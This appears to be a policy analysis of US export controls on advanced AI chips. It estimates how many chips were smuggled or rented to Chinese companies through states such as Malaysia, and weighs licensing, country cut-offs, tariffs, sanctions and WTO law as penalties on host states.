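In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. Its reporters examined sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people involved in the trade. The quarter was unusual because Chinese buyers had just lost access to a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling them legally.

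Nvidia's chief executive said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and pointed to the size and weight of the company's newest systems. The Gatekeeper guilty pleas five months later disproved the general claim, though they involved only a few thousand chips. The larger totals still depend on reporting, inference and unproven charges.

Evidence on rental comes mostly from single companies and sites, such as ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. The Financial Times also reported in January 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion on AI infrastructure outside China that year, nearly all of it for computing based on Nvidia chips, although ByteDance said the report was incorrect. Adding such figures together risks counting the same servers more than once, because they may appear in a budget, an import record and a customer contract.

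To make the amounts comparable, the table below converts them into H200s of equal total processing performance (TPP). A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it counts as roughly 2.3 H200s. Where only a sum of money is known, the lower figure assumes H200s at $37,500 each, including a share of the server cost, and the higher figure assumes B200s at about $69,000 each, the price implied by the reported cost of the ByteDance site.

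| Flow | Reported size | Rough equivalent in H200s | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million | 4,300 | Guilty pleas; includes attempted exports |
| Super Micro case, April and May 2025 | At least $510 million | 14,000 to 17,000 | Indictment |
| Smuggling in three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | 27,000 to 33,000 | Contracts and interviews |
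| All smuggling in 2024 | 140,000 chips, within a very wide range | Up to 140,000 at the median, and fewer if many were older models | Inference from partial evidence |
| ByteDance's reported use of one Malaysian site | 36,000 B200s | 82,000 | Press reports |
| Megaspeed's imports, 2023 to November 2025 | At least $4.6 billion | 120,000 to 150,000 | Trade data; end users in dispute |

These conversions are approximate. Smugglers charge more than list price, so a given sum buys fewer chips than the table shows. TPP also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which affect how well large groups of chips work together.

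One rented site may provide nearly twenty times as much computing power as all the hardware in the Operation Gatekeeper smuggling case. A penalty scheme that counted only smuggled hardware could miss much of the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad.

The median estimate of smuggling in 2024 and Megaspeed's imports over nearly three years are each close, in computing power, to the most that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, was expected to produce in 2025. In June of that year the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Its best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, ran at about four-fifths of the H200's speed, so Huawei's output would have equalled at most 160,000 H200s.

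Huawei has been trying to grow quickly. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, equivalent to some 480,000 H200s. Shortages of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need could have kept it from reaching that target. If Huawei met it, smuggling on the scale of 2024 would supply the equivalent of a little under a third of its 910C output. In 2025, the same amount of smuggling could have supplied nearly as much as Huawei's total output.

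Some of Huawei's output also depended on an earlier diversion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million silicon dies for Huawei's AI chips because front companies had hidden the real customer. Each 910C chip uses two dies, so that is enough for up to a million chips before losses in assembly. Counts of Chinese chips therefore include some whose main component was made in Taiwan.

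Nvidia produces so much computing power that even small leaks matter. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. On that estimate, if 1 per cent of Nvidia's output reached Chinese users by resale or rental, they would gain computing power equal to about a quarter of Huawei's output that year.

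## Denying AI hardware to a whole country

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Megaspeed and its affiliates on the Entity List, it cut off only those seven companies. The proposal to penalise states would also deny chips to universities, hospitals and rival data centres in the same country, in the hope of making their government act. The United States can deny chips to a whole country with almost no notice. So far it has placed only mild restrictions on friendly and neutral states, to manage the risk of diversion rather than to punish a government.

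### Four degrees of denial

| Measure | What happens when a local company orders 1,000 H200s | Where the United States has applied it to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement | The seller applies, and BIS decides | Malaysia, Singapore and three others since November 2026 |
| Cap | BIS normally approves the order if the country is below its limit, and refuses it if not | Most of the world, under a 2025 rule that BIS never enforced |
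| Presumption of denial | BIS refuses unless the seller can show why this order deserves an exception | China, for the most powerful chips |
| Country cut-off | BIS refuses every order, and the government may also stop repairs, software and services | No host state |

A licence requirement lets BIS review each order in advance, attach conditions or refuse it, but does not by itself block sales. It can still work as a temporary cut-off if officials leave applications undecided. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the United States had slowed the licensing of large AI chip sales to the Middle East while it reviewed the security risks, so buyers there had to wait even though their orders had not been formally refused.

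A cap gives buyers more certainty, but BIS has to count the chips and decide how to treat those that break or leave the country. A presumption of denial requires no count, but it is harder on honest buyers, who have to justify each order.

Export rules can treat chips differently within one country. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced an easier review for China that covers only chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 is too fast. A penalty on a host state could likewise withhold only the newest generation, so that hospitals and universities could still buy older chips.

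### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS came closest to limiting whole countries in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world. It then eased the requirement for some destinations, which in effect sorted the world into three tiers:

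- A favoured group contained the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- A capped group contained most other countries. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its limit and would refuse licences after that.
- The D:5 countries and Macau stayed under a presumption of denial.

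BIS chose the favoured group based on whether a government had measures to prevent diversion and whether its companies were likely to use advanced AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies. NATO membership did not guarantee a place in that group. Poland and Portugal, both in NATO, were in the capped group with Malaysia and Singapore.

The rule set its limits in TPP. The table converts them into H100s, an Nvidia chip with the same TPP as the H200, 15,824.

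| What the limit applied to | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer in a year, with no licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| A capped country, 2025 to 2027 in total | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| A capped country whose government had given security assurances | Up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

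The cap did not include chips that approved companies owned, so it mainly limited buyers BIS had not vetted. By 2027, an operator that passed a security review could have held more than six times the cap in a single country, and several such operators could have worked there at the same time. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s in Malaysia total about 1.3 billion TPP, more than one and a half times the basic cap for the whole country. Malaysia could have hosted them only with an approved operator or by using most of a doubled cap.

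To double its cap, a government had to assure Washington that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. This rewarded cooperation rather than penalizing refusal, since a government that declined kept its existing cap.

Under the rule, chips that a country lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale would no longer have counted towards its cap. Resale to China without a licence would still have been illegal, but once BIS accepted that a chip had gone, the country would have had room under its cap to import another. This undercuts the MERICS argument that a cap would discourage sales to China because each leaked chip would leave one fewer at home.

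The rule would also have required developers to get a licence before sending abroad the unpublished weights of an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security would usually have refused licences for exports outside the favoured group. It placed no new restriction on using such models over the internet.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and partner governments, according to Morrison Foerster. The caps and the control on model weights stayed in the regulations without effect until BIS formally removed them in November 2026.

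That delay left exporters unsure whether the 2023 headquarters rule on Chinese-owned subsidiaries still applied to the most powerful chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for those chips into the same part of the regulations as its new worldwide licensing system, which BIS had stopped enforcing.

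BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had applied all along. A spokesperson said the agency was clarifying rules that "have been in place since 2023" (Quartz, 2026). On this view, the gap that Feith described to the Senate never existed in law. Exporters had some reason to think otherwise, because BIS had taken a year to say so. American exporters did not understand the restriction, so Malaysian officials could hardly have enforced it.

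The guidance also allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using, storing and servicing chips already in place until BIS said otherwise, Crowell & Moring noted.

### The withdrawn draft of March 2026

The Trump administration considered a replacement that would have required more of governments. On 5 March 2026, Reuters reported on a draft under which exports of 200,000 chips or more might depend on the foreign country giving security guarantees or investing in American AI data centres. A buyer of fewer than 1,000 chips could have avoided needing a licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer installed software that prevented them from being linked into larger clusters. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft about a week later without publishing it.

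A security guarantee would have made a later penalty easier to justify, because a government that let chips be diverted would have broken its own promise. Investment in American data centres does nothing to prevent diversion. The threshold of 200,000 chips was also very high, at four times the basic country cap of 2025 even if all the chips were H100s. Everything that Megaspeed's affiliates reportedly imported into several countries over almost three years would have fallen below it, so a government could have hosted a company like that without promising Washington anything.

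### The rule on rented computing power

The rule now in force appeared on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. Its rental provision requires a supplier to have a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking questions. The provision also covers indirect supply, including through a local cloud company that rents out the servers on the operator's behalf.

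The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews these applications case by case, but a Chinese company that wants to own servers in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. The rule is therefore less strict on renting than on owning.

Each new generation takes fewer chips to reach the threshold. The figures below for the two newest chips are based on Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
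|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 333 |
| B300, as sold in GB300 racks | About 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin, due from the second half of 2026 | 140,000 to 200,000 | 60 to 86 |

Nvidia sells its newest chips in racks of 72 that work as one machine. Three GB300 racks exceed the threshold. A single Rubin rack comes close to the threshold or exceeds it, depending on whether BIS counts the higher speed that Nvidia advertises for running trained models.

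The threshold is low compared with what training the largest models requires. At full rated speed, 758 H200s would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers far more than the training of the largest models, but it does not affect a university group or a small company with a few dozen chips.

An operator cannot always avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster described as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit. For example, three halls in Johor that each provide 5,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers would together exceed the threshold if they shared their work, but none would exceed it if the operator ran them separately.

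A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H200s from each of twenty unconnected operators, 14,000 in total, without any operator needing a licence. It could not easily train one large model on chips spread across separate operators, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly, but it could serve a finished model to its users, since each answer needs only a few chips.

It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of an operator's Chinese customers together. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing power supplied "to or for an entity", but the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote of companies in the plural. An operator with ten Chinese customers, each renting 200 H200s, would need a licence if they are counted together, but might not if they are counted separately. The public can comment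 on the rule until 19 January 2027, and BIS may clarify this afterwards.

The rule also covers changes of use. If an operator imports chips for Malaysian banks and two years later rents most of them to ByteDance, it needs a licence at that point, even if someone else handled the original import. Without this provision, an operator could avoid needing a licence by signing its Chinese contracts the day after the servers arrived. But BIS has no shipment to inspect when a contract changes, so it has to learn of the change from the operator, an informer or the host government.

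Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The immediate threat is to their next order of chips, so operators that do not plan to expand have less to fear.

The rule has two gaps that could matter a great deal. First, BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a person sees, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. ByteDance's TikTok depends on such a system, but the same servers can also train a language model, so someone would have to check what they are running. Second, the rule requires licences for exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to cover a data centre in Virginia that rents chips to ByteDance.

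### Licences for five countries

The other part of the rule requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, regardless of the final customer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The rule also restored the older licence requirements for the D:1 and D:4 groups, which include the United Arab Emirates.

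Buyers owned by US-headquartered companies do not need the new country licence. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reported that the exemption depends on monthly reports to BIS. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without applying for the licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply. The exemption does not cover the rental part of the rule, so the American company still needs a licence to sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

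The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. It has reduced the ways a factory can overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is based in a place that needs a licence, so local designers, such as a start-up in Singapore with its own AI chip, may also find it harder to get their chips made.

This falls well short of a penalty on a state. BIS listed the five countries because of risk, without finding wrongdoing by any of their governments, and chose the mildest of the four measures. The exemption also spares American cloud companies, which are among the largest buyers of AI chips in the region. The burden falls on other companies that want to buy chips there, including many with no Chinese customers.

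The rule comes closer to a penalty when it warns countries that "tolerate evasion". Commerce mentioned further licence requirements for chips, along with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system. The other measures it listed, Entity List designations and temporary export bans, would apply to the people and companies involved.

The new licence requirement also makes it easier to impose the harsher measure of cutting off a whole country, because BIS now sees most large orders for the five countries before the chips leave. To punish one of them, it could tell its licensing officers to presume denial for that country only. Unless it also ended the exemption for American companies there, they could go on installing chips and renting them to local customers.

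### What a cut-off would cover

A full cut-off would have to specify which goods and services it covered. New chips would be the easiest to cover, because the foreign direct product rule already brings nearly all of them under US jurisdiction. But smugglers would start bringing hardware into the country for banned buyers, and BIS would have to watch neighbouring states for front companies.

Blocking repairs would require a separate rule change. When a chip fails, the operator usually sends it back and receives a replacement, which is a new export. US rules have a standing exception for one-for-one replacement of parts, which BIS would have to withdraw for the country concerned. The May 2026 guidance, by contrast, let operators keep servicing equipment even where Chinese ownership was in question.

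Software updates would be harder to stop. AI chips depend on drivers, the programs that let other software use the hardware, and on libraries that the chipmaker improves several times a year. The United States could forbid Nvidia from supplying updates to customers in the country, but many of these files are free to download, and a friend abroad could pass them on. Even if the updates stopped, the versions already installed would keep working, though without security fixes and with poorer support for new kinds of model.

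Local companies could still use AI hardware if they were able to rent chips in Japan or the United States through cloud services, though they would lose convenience and some control over their data. The November rule restricts supply only to companies from D:5 countries and Macau. BIS would have to write a similar restriction for companies headquartered in the penalised state, and even that might not cover data centres on American soil. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the November rule "materially narrows" the exception for cloud computing in the agency's 2009 and 2014 opinions without overturning it entirely.

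To deny a country AI models too, the government would have to restore the export classification for model weights, which BIS removed in November 2026. Without it, no export rule singles out the weights of closed models, and BIS never restricted ordinary use of models over the internet. American developers can refuse customers in a particular country, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do in China under their own terms, but the government would probably need sanctions law to make them refuse. Local companies could also download open-weight models, including several from China, because the developers publish the weights for anyone to use.

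Losing access to chipmaking tools would hurt some host states more than losing AI chips. Singapore's government says it makes about one in ten of the world's chips and a fifth of the world's chipmaking equipment. Malaysia packages and tests about 13 per cent of the world's chips. Many of the factories belong to American companies, such as Micron in Singapore and Intel in Penang. If Washington withheld machines and spare parts, it would harm those companies and disrupt the supply of ordinary chips to American buyers. The same measure would do less harm to both sides in Thailand or Brazil, which have smaller chip industries.

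A cut-off that covered only new AI chips would be easy to write but would leave many substitutes available. A broader one would block some of these, but it would require new rules on cloud computing and models, and much of the harm would fall on companies that had nothing to do with the transfer.

### How quickly a cut-off could begin

The United States could stop new shipments within days. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the agency change its controls in a final rule without prior notice or public comment. Johnson reported that Commerce used the same act to impose the November rule.

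BIS can act even faster by writing to individual companies. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that a letter from the US government required it to get a licence, effective immediately, to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The general rule followed in October. Since Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI chips, one letter could stop most sales to a host state before BIS published a regulation.

A denial usually exempts goods already in transit. Morrison Foerster noted that the November rule gave qualifying shipments 30 days to arrive. The exemption is fair to sellers who could not have known of the change, and it adds little to a country's stock of hardware.

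A cut-off can also end quickly. On 30 September 2025, BIS published its rule on companies at least half owned by a listed company. It suspended the rule on 10 November and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. A host state that expects Washington to reverse a cut-off may choose to wait.

### What happens to chips already installed

Cutting off a country's supply of AI hardware works by preventing it from adding computing capacity while the rest of the world keeps buying. Servers already installed would keep running for as long as their parts last, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches.

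The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the total computing power of the world's AI chips had been growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a country starts with a share s of the world's total and can add nothing, its share after t years is:

share = s × ((1 − f) / g)^t

Here g is the factor by which the world's total grows each year, and f is the fraction of the country's chips that fail each year and are not replaced. Some evidence on failures comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Over 54 days its engineers recorded 220 unexpected interruptions from faulty chips or their memory, an annual rate of about 9 per cent. This rate is probably too high an estimate of f, because not every fault destroys a chip.

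For a country that begins with 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power, the formula gives the following shares.

| Time since the cut-off | With repairs (f = 0) | Without repairs (f = 9 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| One year | 0.61 per cent | 0.55 per cent |
| Two years | 0.18 per cent | 0.15 per cent |
| Three years | 0.06 per cent | 0.04 per cent |

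Nearly all of the decline comes from growth elsewhere. Withholding spare parts makes little difference, which is a reason to save that measure for a later penalty.

The result depends on the growth rate, which could slow. As a rough check, the AI Diffusion Rule's limit for one approved company rose eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027, or about 2.8-fold a year, in line with BIS's forecast for growth in the largest training clusters. At that rate, the country's share would still fall from 2 per cent to 0.25 per cent in two years.

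A shrinking share of the world's AI hardware matters most to a government that wants its companies to train leading models. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud would notice much less, since its servers would still do the same work and better software may get more out of them. Construction would suffer sooner, because a developer with a half-built data centre and a power contract but no chips would start losing money at once.

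The same growth makes a cut-off less effective if it is announced in advance. A country whose stock grows at the world's rate adds about a third to it every 90 days. A government given 90 days' notice of a cut-off could let importers stock up in that time, and they would probably buy faster than usual. BIS gave three days' notice in November. A penalty scheme that first gave governments a fair chance to respond would need to limit imports during the warning period, perhaps with a temporary cap.

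A cut-off could also increase rentals to Chinese companies for a time. Operators that ignore the November rule now risk losing their future supply of chips, but that threat would no longer deter them once Washington had cut off the whole country. They would still need paying customers for their existing servers, and Chinese companies may offer the best price. To keep some leverage over them, the United States would have to exempt operators that show inspectors their customer lists, or threaten them with something other than the loss of chips.

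## Economic penalties on a state and the law behind them

Economic penalties can put pressure on a government that cares little about AI, or whose chips Washington has already cut off, because the state still sells other goods to Americans and its banks still need dollars. Since February 2026 the president has had no quick way to put a tariff on a single state for passing on chips. Financial sanctions, which can do far more damage, can still start on the day the president signs an order.

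### Tariffs after the Supreme Court's ruling

Until February 2026, President Trump could put a tariff on one country into force within days of announcing it. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president control foreign trade and finance after declaring a national emergency. The think tank Brookings called the act "the fastest tool for imposing broad country-level duties". On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The White House had proposed "secondary tariffs" in its AI Action Plan before the ruling.

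The president still has tariff powers under four older statutes, but two of them, Sections 122 and 232, are poorly suited to this purpose. Section 122 allows a tariff of up to 15 per cent for 150 days to address a balance-of-payments problem and is meant for imports in general. Trump used it for a 10 per cent global tariff, and in May the US trade court ruled two to one that he had exceeded his authority, as Almazora (2026) reported in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*. Section 232 covers goods whose import threatens national security. The Commerce Department has up to 270 days to investigate, and its evidence must concern the goods themselves, so a Malaysian trader's resale of servers would not justify a tariff on Malaysian furniture.

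Section 338, a 1930 provision, is faster. It lets the president impose a tariff of up to 50 per cent on a country that treats American goods worse than those of other countries. No president had used it before 20 July 2026, when Trump put a 50 per cent tariff on about $20 billion of annual imports from Canada, to start 30 days later (Harrell and Hillman, *Prospective Legal Challenges to Trump's Section 338 Tariffs Against Canada*, 2026). He has since used it to ban some Canadian goods altogether. A food importer challenged the tariffs in the trade court in October (CP24, *U.S. food importer sues Trump over Canada tariffs*, 2026). Even if the tariffs survive, a court would have an obvious reason to strike down a chip penalty based on Section 338, because a host state that lets traders resell Nvidia servers to China is not discriminating against American goods.

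That leaves Section 301, the best fit. It lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, act against a foreign government's practice if it is "unreasonable" and burdens or restricts US commerce. It sets no maximum tariff rate. Since 24 July 2026, USTR has used it to impose tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on imports from 60 economies over forced labour, including 10 per cent for Malaysia, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026). Malaysia's lower rate depends on reforms it has promised, as Yusof (2026) noted in *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*. Washington is therefore already basing tariffs partly on how willing governments are to police private business, much as a chip penalty would.

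USTR would have difficulty showing that resale burdens US commerce. When a reseller buys Nvidia servers and sends them to Shenzhen, an American company has gained a sale, and the harm is to US security. USTR would have a better case over rental, because if a host state lets local operators ignore the November rule on rented computing power, those operators can take business from American competitors that obey it.

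Section 301 is also slow. USTR generally has 12 months to finish an investigation, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Regarding Excess Capacity in Manufacturing Sectors*. USTR tried to speed up those cases, which it brought against countries accused of building more factories than the world needs. It opened them on 11 March 2026 and announced findings against 14 economies on 25 November, but duties are unlikely before January. A government facing a similar case over chips would have most of a year to prosecute the reseller and offer reforms. If Washington mainly wants the reforms, the delay may do little harm.

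A chip tariff would also come on top of others. USTR has proposed ceilings of 18 per cent for Malaysia and 20 per cent for Singapore in the factory cases, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). Malaysian officials are holding Washington to an earlier promise of 19 per cent in total, and would see another 10 points as a breach, whatever the reason for it. A government facing several tariffs for different offences may doubt that stopping the chip trade would lower the total.

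The Commerce Department's November 2026 warning to countries that tolerate evasion mentioned "import restrictions", but the department alone can't impose a tariff on a country. Section 233 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the president restrict imports from anyone who has violated a national security export control. The penalty applies only to the violator, so it could stop a reseller's goods but not the whole country's. The administration would probably need a new law from Congress to quickly impose a tariff on a state for chip transfers.

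### Preferences, loans and sanctions

| Instrument | US legal authority | Who decides | How fast | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff on a state's goods | Section 301 | USTR, under the president's direction | Up to a year, sometimes longer | US importers and their customers; the state's exporters |
| Loss of trade preferences | The law or agreement that grants them | The president, or Congress for ordinary trade status | About two months for developing-country preferences | The same groups |
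| Suspension of aid or state-backed investment | Aid laws; the charters of US lending agencies | The president, the State Department and the agencies' boards | Days or weeks for new projects | Local projects; US exporters and investors |
| Secondary sanctions on state companies and banks | IEEPA | The president, then the Treasury | The same day | The target, its customers and its US partners |
| Limits on banking and borrowing | IEEPA; Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act | The president or the Treasury | Days under IEEPA, usually months under Section 311 | Local borrowers; US lenders and bondholders |

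Washington has few trade preferences to withdraw from the richer host states. It removed Singapore from its main preference programme for developing countries in the 1980s and Malaysia in the 1990s, and the programme lapsed at the end of 2020. A newer kind of preference could matter more. According to Newsroom America, Singapore's proposed tariff ceiling would fall from 20 to 10 per cent if it concluded a trade agreement with the United States. Washington could keep the ceiling at 20 per cent by refusing to sign, without making any finding about chips.

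Cutting aid is a weak threat because the states with the largest data centre industries do not depend on it. Withholding state-backed finance is a somewhat stronger one. In its October 2025 trade agreement with Malaysia, the United States agreed to consider supporting investment there through two federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation. The Export-Import Bank normally has to judge applications on financial grounds, but its charter lets the president have it refuse credit in order to help enforce export controls. However, the bank exists to finance purchases from American companies, so if it refused a loan for American turbines, the host state might buy German ones.

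Sanctions remain the quickest and harshest of these measures because the Supreme Court's ruling left most of IEEPA intact. The president can still freeze a foreign company's assets, forbid Americans to deal with it or ban imports from a country, though he may not use the act to put a tariff on those imports. In August 2026 the trade court upheld his use of the act to end the duty exemption for low-value parcels, as Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break* reported.

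Secondary sanctions penalise third parties for dealing with a sanctioned country or company. For chips, the US president might issue an order against any foreign bank that knowingly handled payments for diverted servers. The Treasury could then bar that bank from holding accounts with American banks, through which most dollar payments pass. A large commercial bank could hardly do international business without such accounts. Malaysia's trade ministry warned companies about possible secondary sanctions when it tightened its own rules on chip exports in July 2025, according to The Exchange Asia's *Malaysia Mandates Strategic Trade Permit for US-Origin AI Chip Exports*.

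The effects of such measures are hard to contain. When the Treasury freezes a company's assets, it applies the same restrictions to any business in which that company holds a stake of at least 50 percent. Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, wholly owns PSA International, which runs most of the country's container terminals. If the Treasury froze Temasek's assets, American shipping companies could no longer pay to use one of the world's busiest ports without a special licence. The United States would then be disrupting its own supply routes in response to the transfer of a few hundred servers. The threat is therefore most credible against a single bank or state company proven to have taken part in a transfer, and much less credible against a state's main financial institutions.

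Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act is narrower. The Treasury can use it to restrict American banks' dealings with a foreign bank, or with a whole country, that it judges a "primary money laundering concern". Section 311 would fit a bank that moved money for shell companies buying servers, but not a government whose data centres openly rented chips to Alibaba and received ordinary payments.

### What Malaysia agreed to

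Washington could penalise a host state that broke a promise to enforce US export controls. Malaysia came close to making such a promise on 26 October 2025, in the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025). Under Article 5.2, Malaysia is to use its own regulatory process to match every unilateral US export control "in force" and to stop its companies from weakening those controls or filling the gap they leave in the market.

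This wording goes well beyond a promise to cooperate, because it covers controls that the United States adopted alone. It plainly covers the resale of H200s to China, which US rules already restricted when the two governments signed. It covers rental less clearly, because the United States restricted rented computing power a year after the signing, and "in force" could mean in force at the time of signing or at any time afterwards. Malaysia's promise about the Entity List is weaker. Malaysia agreed to cooperate, as far as its own law allows, "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with listed companies.

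The article also allows the United States, if it finds that Malaysia is cooperating on security, to take this into account when administering US export controls, for example by approving licences faster.

Article 7.4 allows either side to review the agreement and act under its own domestic law if it thinks the other has not complied. It must first notify the other side and seek consultations "when practicable". The agreement provides for no independent panel and sets no limit on the size of the response, so the United States would judge the breach itself and choose the penalty.

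A binding clause would also solve much of the legal problem with Section 301. USTR has to show a burden on US commerce when it calls a practice unreasonable, but not when a foreign government violates a trade agreement. If Article 5.2 were in force and Malaysia ignored resellers, USTR could rely on the breach. It would still have to investigate and consult first.

But the agreement is not in force. It takes effect 60 days after the two governments confirm in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, and Malaysia never ratified it, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. In March 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told a local newspaper that the agreement was "null and void" because the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs behind it (The Star, *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). The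 risk-analysis company RANE (2026) noted that neither government had produced written notice ending it. Yet in November Johari was still invoking the deal's 19 per cent tariff (Malaysiakini, *'You promised us 19pct'*, 2026).

Malaysia still wants the agreement's tariff ceiling, and the United States still wants the alignment on export controls. For now, Washington can complain that Malaysia is ignoring an agreement it signed, but cannot accuse it of breaking a binding obligation. Soon after the ruling, Focus Malaysia's *Trade deals in limbo as ASEAN awaits ratification window* reported that Indonesia and Cambodia had also signed but not ratified their agreements.

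### What trade law allows

The United States and all the host states discussed here belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under its most-favoured-nation rule, a member that gives one country's goods a lower tariff must give the same rate to like goods from every other member, with exceptions such as free trade areas. Members have also promised not to raise tariffs above agreed ceilings. A penalty tariff on Malaysia alone would probably break both commitments, and cutting off exports to a country would conflict with separate rules against export bans and unequal restrictions.

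The United States would defend either measure under the national security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The exception lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military, and war or "other emergency in international relations". Washington has long argued that each member alone decides whether the exception applies.

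WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel ruled on Russia's restrictions on goods travelling from Ukraine across Russian territory. It decided that a panel can judge for itself whether an emergency exists. Under its ruling, the member has wide freedom to judge what its security requires, but the measure must have a believable connection to the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly become an emergency.

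In 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States in two sets of cases, finding no emergency in international relations that would justify its steel and aluminium tariffs or its rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as made in China. In the Hong Kong case, the panel accepted that relations were tense but noted that trade and cooperation continued in many areas. This reasoning would make it harder to defend a penalty on a state that trains with US forces and buys American aircraft. Washington could reply that the emergency is in its relations with China, since Article XXI doesn't require the emergency to involve the state the measure targets.

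Even then, the connection would be much stronger for chip restrictions than for tariffs. Refusing to send AI chips to a country from which they leak to the Chinese military directly protects the interest at stake, whereas a tariff on rubber gloves protects it only if the tariff makes the government change its conduct. A panel could accept that link as plausible, but it would probably question the tariff more closely than the chip restriction.

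A host state that won its case would gain little. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked appointments. The United States appealed against the 2022 rulings, so they are not binding. Malaysia could win before a panel and still have no authorised way to retaliate. It could cite the ruling when asking other governments for support, or raise its own tariffs without WTO permission.

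### Whether the United States is applying its law abroad

International law generally lets a state make rules for its own territory, its own citizens, and some foreign conduct that harms it. When a Malaysian company sells a Taiwanese-made server to another company in Malaysia, the sale may involve no Americans, and nothing crosses a US border. Critics object that the United States has no right to require a licence for that sale. The US government replies that the server exists because of American technology, and that the United States may set conditions on how that technology is used. This reply is more persuasive for a chip designed in California than for one whose only American connection is a machine in the factory that made it.

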